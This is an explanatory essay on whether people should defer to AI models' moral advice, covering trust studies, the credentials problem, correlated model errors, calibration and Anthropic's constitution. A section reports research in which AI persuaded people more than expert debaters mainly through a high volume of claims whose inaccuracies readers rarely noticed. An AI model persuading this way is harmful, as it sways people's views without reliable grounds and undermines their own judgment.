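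*Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) compared GPT-4's advice with Kwame Anthony Appiah's on 20 dilemmas from his column, The Ethicist. The researchers showed GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies so that it could match his style. Participants included ethics experts (academics and clergy) and MBA students as well as lay people, because lay people might miss flaws that an expert would notice. Without knowing who had written which advice, participants rated the two sources' advice as about equally useful, but when they had to choose, they preferred GPT-4's 57% of the time.

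| Group | Chose GPT-4's advice |
|---|---|
| Lay people | 59.6% |
| Ethics experts | 55.5% |
| MBA students | 51.3% |

Only the lay people's preference was statistically significant, and only 11 experts took part in this comparison.

In a second experiment with 642 people, participants who hadn't seen any advice preferred to get it from an AI in only 27.4% of dilemmas. Others read both pieces of advice and chose the AI's in 46.8% of dilemmas when the researchers labelled the source, and in 53.7% when they didn't. The rise from 27.4% is hard to interpret because the first group was asked whose advice they would prefer, while the others were asked which advice was more useful. The 7-point difference between labelled and unlabelled advice is a better measure of people's reluctance to rely on AI.

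These ratings don't show that the advice was right. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that quick judgments by online raters may be less reliable than Appiah's own long-considered judgment. Style may also have influenced the ratings. In Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues' *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), 299 American adults compared moral evaluations by GPT-4 and by undergraduates, and thought more highly of GPT-4's. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes this to the model's language. Meincke and colleagues accept that they didn't separate the substance of the advice from how well the model expressed it.

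People sometimes follow a model's moral advice even when the model gives no reasons. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), participants received advice on whether to sacrifice one life to save five. The advice influenced their judgments whether or not it came with an argument, which suggests that some participants were deferring to the model.

### Whether people expect a smarter AI to be more moral

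*Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) reports nine preregistered studies with nearly 4,000 British participants. In one study, participants read about either a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI and rated that character from 1 to 7 on several traits. They then read that a breakthrough had raised the character's intelligence from very low to superhuman, and rated the character again. The researchers defined intelligence narrowly, as the ability to achieve whatever goals one has. The table shows roughly how many points the ratings rose.

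| Trait | Tom | OmegaAI |
|---|---|---|
| Moral competence | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Moral motivation | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Trustworthiness | 0.2 | 2.0 |

Moral competence meant understanding moral norms, predicting good and bad outcomes and explaining moral judgments. Moral motivation meant caring about harm, fairness and helping others. People expected both to rise with intelligence, although the story described no change in Tom's or OmegaAI's goals. They initially rated OmegaAI less trustworthy than Tom, but its gain in trustworthiness roughly closed that gap. Tom's own gain could be due to chance. In another study, people expected greater intelligence to make an AI both more trustworthy and more dangerous.

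These expectations conflict with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent of any intelligence could have almost any goals. Myers and Everett don't treat the thesis as settled. They accept that more capable models currently tend to match human moral intuitions better, but they attribute this largely to developers' safety training. People who trust today's models because they are intelligent could therefore be right to trust them but mistaken about the reason, and the same reasoning could lead them to mistakenly trust a capable model without that training.

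An adviser needs moral motivation as well as competence, because an adviser that knows the right answer may have goals that lead it to give a different one. The competence shown in these studies is also mostly knowledge of the norms people hold, and a model could know exactly what British people think about eating lamb without knowing whether they are right.

### The case for deference

The best argument for deference is that a model may be better informed than the person asking, less biased and well calibrated. Suppose Ruth is deciding whether it is wrong to eat meat. She may have read a few books on the subject, while a model has learned from far more text than she could read in a lifetime. It probably knows more about farming, nutrition and animal pain, and has fewer false beliefs about them. Ruth also has a personal stake, because she likes lamb or because her friends would be shocked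 to see her eat it. A model doesn't eat, so it doesn't have that stake. Some models are also well calibrated on questions that researchers can check, such as how long people live, and several AI systems now forecast about as well as the best human forecasters. Ruth would normally defer to a doctor with these advantages.

Even if a model has no personal stake in the answer to a moral question, its developer may have one. For example, Ruth might ask whether AI companies should pay authors whose books they use for training.

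The advantage in factual knowledge is real, and it can make a model a better moral adviser even if it is no wiser about values. Suppose a sound moral verdict needs both the right facts and the right weighing of values. Ruth gets the facts right 70% of the time and the model 95% of the time, but each weighs the values correctly only 60% of the time. If the two kinds of error are independent, their chances of getting both right are:

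Ruth: 0.70 × 0.60 = 42%

The model: 0.95 × 0.60 = 57%

The model would be the better guide, but it would be badly overconfident if it were as sure of its moral verdicts as of its factual claims. Someone who gave its verdicts a 95% chance of being right because of its factual record would also be overconfident, by 38 points.

### Whether a factual record carries over

Cholbi (2018), in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, holds that moral expertise includes more than factual knowledge. An expert on end-of-life ethics needs to know both which treatments prolong life and when prolonging a life is right.

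Some reasoning skills, such as noticing contradictions and looking for missing evidence, help with both factual and moral questions. Calibration may not transfer as easily, because it seems to depend on feedback, which contested moral questions don't provide. Kim and Flanigan's results also suggest caution, since a model's high confidence predicted resistance to pressure on factual questions but not on moral ones.

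Models can even have moral biases that people lack. PsyPost describes research in which models favoured inaction over action more strongly than people did, and were also biased towards answering "yes" or "no", which people were not. If Ruth asks a model biased towards "no" whether she should confront a friend, it might say no, and then say no again when she asks whether she should stay silent. One of the researchers warned against mistaking compelling advice for sound advice.

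How much a factual record should count depends on how closely good factual judgment and good moral judgment go together. Suppose Ruth thinks an adviser has a 50% chance of being a good moral judge. She also thinks that 90% of good moral judges have an excellent factual record, and that 80% of bad ones do too. Learning that the adviser has such a record should raise her estimate only slightly:

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 53%

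If only 20% of bad moral judges had such a record, the answer would be about 82%. To find out which figure is closer, someone would have to know which advisers are good moral judges.

In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, researchers asked two models 1,000 times each whether to push the man in Footbridge. GPT-4o answered "no" 89.0% of the time and never "yes". The reasoning model o1-mini answered "yes" 40.1% of the time and "no" 19.4%, and usually refused or avoided the question otherwise. Someone who thinks better reasoning leads to better moral judgment could treat o1-mini's answers as some evidence for pushing the man, while someone who is sure that pushing him is wrong could treat them as evidence against o1-mini.

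### The credentials problem

Cholbi calls the underlying difficulty the credentials problem:

1. A person who already knows the answers to hard moral questions has no need of a moral expert.
2. A person who doesn't know the answers can't tell whether a supposed expert's answers are right.
3. So the people who need a moral expert can't identify one by checking the answers.

The same seems true of any expert, but in most other fields outsiders can check the results, as with Nguyen's mechanic.

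Sarah McGrath connects this difficulty with a puzzle for moral realists in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011). If there are moral facts, some people should know them better than others, and deferring to those people should seem as normal as deferring to a geographer. Yet many people find moral deference suspicious. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* suggests that this is for the same reason they find it suspicious to defer to a peer, who is no better placed to know the answer. If so, nothing would be wrong with Ruth deferring to an AI that was clearly better placed than she was, but she would still need a way to find out that it was.

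Cholbi argues that a moral expert must also know the correct or best moral theory and use it to give advice. If so, Ruth's task is even harder, because she can't choose between a utilitarian adviser and a Kantian one without some idea of which theory is right, and philosophers have disagreed about that for centuries.

Schmittat and Burgmer found in *Lay Beliefs in Moral Expertise* that people expect moral experts to be virtuous more than formally qualified, and expect the reverse of medical experts. Virtue is a difficult basis for deferring to a chatbot, because its kind and patient manner may come from training. It is also a difficult basis for deferring to a person, since recognising virtue takes moral judgment, and someone may have admirable habits without good answers to hard questions.

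One reply to the credentials problem is to test advisers on easy questions. Ruth already knows that torturing a cat for fun is wrong, so she can reject any adviser that approves of it. This rules out terrible advisers, but nearly every mainstream model would pass, including models that disagree with each other about hard cases.

Another reply is that judging an argument is easier than inventing one. A weak chess player can often see why a move is brilliant after someone explains it. Similarly, Ruth might recognise a good moral argument that she couldn't have found herself. This is a good reason to listen to a model, but if the argument convinces her, she is no longer deferring. She also has to be able to tell a good argument from a merely persuasive one.

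A third reply is that the lives of people who take the advice can provide feedback. If an adviser's clients repair their friendships and stop regretting their decisions, that is some evidence of good judgment. This evidence is most useful for personal dilemmas, where the people affected can report how things turned out. It is much less useful for Ruth's question, since the lamb can't report anything and her own life may go equally well either way. Someone also has to decide which changes count as improvements, and people with different values will disagree about some of them.

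As a fourth test, researchers could train models only on texts from before 1800, ask them about slavery and see whether more capable models were more likely to condemn it. This would test whether better reasoning helps a model overcome moral errors in its training texts. The test assumes that today's view of slavery is correct, which few people would dispute. But researchers could score only questions that people have since settled, and these may differ from the questions that remain contested.

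Developers can avoid choosing among moral theories by copying an expert, but then they must choose which expert to copy. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (2025) discusses MedEthEx, an early program that learned from a medical ethicist's judgments about cases such as a patient refusing treatment. The program could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed, so at best it approximated what its one trainer would have advised. *Limitations of Computational Morality* (2026) makes a more basic objection: the claim that artificial moral experts could improve people's morality assumes that moral expertise is possible and that machines can have it.

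### When several models agree

Ruth might hope to avoid choosing an expert by asking several models and trusting their answer if they agree. Suppose she has no opinion on a yes-or-no question and asks five advisers, each of whom is right 70% of the time. All five say "yes". If their errors are independent, the chance that "yes" is right is:

0.7⁵ / (0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵) = 0.168 / (0.168 + 0.002) ≈ 98.6%

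If the advisers share all their errors, the other four only repeat what the first one said, and the chance stays at 70%.

Real advisers fall somewhere in between. Suppose they all give one shared answer on some fraction of questions and answer independently on the rest, and Ruth can't tell which kind of question she has asked. The table shows how sure she should be when all five agree.

| Questions with one shared answer | Chance that all five are right |
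|---|---|
| None | 98.6% |
| 10% | 87% |
| 50% | 74% |
| All | 70% |

Consulting several advisers loses much of its benefit if they even occasionally repeat a shared answer. Five advisers who are each right 70% of the time would seldom all agree if they answered independently, so when all five do agree, there is a good chance that they are repeating a shared answer.

Models from different companies could easily share errors, because companies train them on much of the same public text and often use similar methods afterwards. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied 14 models from four families and found that internal representations of moral concepts emerge during the first stage of training, when models learn from large amounts of text, and that later training alters them selectively. They also cite evidence that training on mostly English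 text can skew models towards the values of Western, educated and wealthy societies. If those values are mistaken on some question, models from several companies could make the same mistake.

The study didn't measure shared errors, but agreement rates give a clue. Machidon and colleagues found that three leading models agreed with each other on 91% of short moral questions. If there were two possible answers to each question, independent models that were right 70% of the time would agree on only 58%:

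0.7² + 0.3² = 58%

If the models answered independently, each would have to be correct about 95% of the time for them to agree on 91% of questions. Either the models were very accurate, perhaps because many of the questions were easy, or their answers weren't independent. Researchers can tell these explanations apart on factual questions by checking whether models make the same mistakes, but they can't do this on contested moral questions. Greater agreement between models in reasoning mode therefore doesn't show that they are approaching the truth on those questions.

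### Persuasive skill as a separate risk

Ruth may plan to listen to a model's arguments and make up her own mind rather than defer to it. In that case, the model's persuasive skill matters as much as its judgment. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a person or an AI that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The table shows how much their ratings changed compared with those of people who chatted about a neutral topic.

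| Persuader | Average shift in points |
|---|---|
| Random lay people | 4.7 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| AI | about 13 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues themselves, and the researchers paid them to prepare. In another experiment, AI also raised more money for Save the Children than professional fundraisers did.

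The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can produce. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When limited to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than coached debaters. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. People were also poor at noticing false claims. The share of inaccurate claims correlated at only 0.05 with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

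An adviser can have this effect without sounding certain. The AI used fewer emphatic words and fewer hedges than the human persuaders, and neither difference explained its advantage. So Ruth can't protect herself just by distrusting advisers who sound too sure.

Being convinced is evidence for a conclusion only if the adviser convinces people more often when it is right than when it is wrong. Suppose Ruth is 50% confident in the adviser's conclusion, and the adviser would convince her 80% of the time if the conclusion were true and 40% of the time if it were false. If it convinces her, her confidence should rise to 67%. If it would convince her 80% of the time in either case, her confidence should stay at 50% even after she is convinced.

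People sometimes distinguish persuasiveness from reliability. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants rated AI advisers that gave mixed help as more persuasive than helpful human advisers (5.3 against 4.5 out of 7), but slightly less reliable (4.0 against 4.3). An adviser's mistakes are harder to detect on contested moral questions, because no answer key will ever reveal them.

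The policy experiments don't show that models mislead people about morality, since the positions the models argued for may have been right. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when they contacted people again after a median of ten months. But someone who asks the same model for advice every week would keep hearing its arguments.

### What Anthropic asks of Claude

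Some developers want their models to express moral uncertainty. Anthropic has written a constitution describing how it wants its model Claude to think and behave. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to approach moral questions with the rigour and humility it would bring to open factual ones, to hold calibrated uncertainty across ethical views instead of adopting a fixed framework, and to respect people's right to reach their own conclusions.

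It would be hard to show that Claude is calibrated across ethical views. Suppose one model gives utilitarianism an 80% chance of being correct and another gives it 40%. Even if philosophers somehow proved one theory right, that single result would not be enough to judge either model's calibration. Substitute tests on hundreds of individual moral questions make more sense.

One sign of poor calibration would be a model that is as confident in its verdict on eating meat as in its verdict on torturing a cat. Another would be a model that is more confident than its consistency justifies, for example if Claude were 95% confident on average but reversed 20% of its verdicts when a tester changed an irrelevant detail.

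A tester could also ask Claude to predict its own behaviour, since those predictions, unlike moral verdicts, can be checked against what happens. Before hearing any objections, Claude could state the chance that its verdict will survive the best objection a panel of philosophers can find. If it says 90% on average but only 70% of its verdicts survive, it is overconfident about its stability by 20 points. The tester would also need to include some bad objections, because otherwise a model that never changes its mind would get a perfect score by always saying 100%.

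Researchers can more easily examine whether a model follows the request not to adopt a fixed framework. *MoReBench* (2025) includes a set of 150 scenarios that test whether a model reasons competently within each of five moral theories. A model could do this well and still rely on one theory whenever a user asks for its opinion, so researchers would also need to look at the verdicts it gives when no theory is specified.

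Humble language alone would be weak evidence, since developers can train a model to say that thoughtful people disagree about every question.

### Uses short of deference

Ruth can benefit from a model's knowledge without adopting its verdict. The options differ in how much of the answer she can check.

| What Ruth asks for | What she can check | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Facts she has overlooked | The sources | A one-sided selection |
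| Objections to her opinion | Whether they apply to her reasons | Objections that sound stronger than they are |
| An argument for a conclusion | Each premise and step | Persuasion by sheer volume |
| A verdict | Very little | Unknown accuracy |

The safest way for Ruth to use a model is to find facts she has overlooked, because its factual record is directly relevant and she can check its claims, such as that most lambs in her country graze outdoors. She should also ask which facts count against the conclusion its answer seems to favour, since a list of true statements can still mislead.

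Asking a model for objections may help with my-side bias. Zhu and Lazar found that models are good at listing considerations, so a model could supply the ones Ruth leaves out. But Perkins's interviews with students showed that objections don't always make people less sure.

Ruth needs to take more care with arguments, because a model can produce them faster than she can evaluate them. She could ask for one short argument at a time, and then for the best argument on the other side. If both convince her equally, she has learned more about the model's skill at arguing than about the moral question of lamb.

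A model's verdict may also have a limited use. Lee, Robson and Sinclair, in *Moral Testimony as Higher-Order Evidence*, explore the view that it is never reasonable to form a moral judgment on someone else's word, but sometimes reasonable to revise one. On this view, another person's disagreement is evidence that Ruth may have made a mistake in her reasoning, rather than direct evidence about the ethics of eating meat.

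Suppose Ruth is 80% sure that serving lamb is wrong, and a model says it is permissible. She thinks the model is right about 70% of such questions and that its errors are independent of hers. Her odds should fall from 4 to about 1.7:

4 × 0.3 / 0.7 ≈ 1.7

That leaves her 63% sure that serving lamb is wrong. If she had deferred completely, she would be 30% sure. If she thought the model did no better than chance on such questions, she should stay at 80%.

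Someone might object that the distinction between revising a judgment and forming one is arbitrary. If the model's answer can move Ruth from 80% to 63%, it is unclear why it can't move a person with no opinion from 50% to 30%. A defender can answer that someone who hasn't thought about the question has no reasoning for the model's answer to cast doubt on. But both calculations depend on the same 70% figure, which the credentials problem makes hard to justify.

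Ruth can also act on a model's advice without believing it. If the model had told her that serving lamb was wrong and she had no settled opinion, she could cook lentils for her guests instead, because she would give up little by doing so. She wouldn't have to tell them that eating lamb is wrong.
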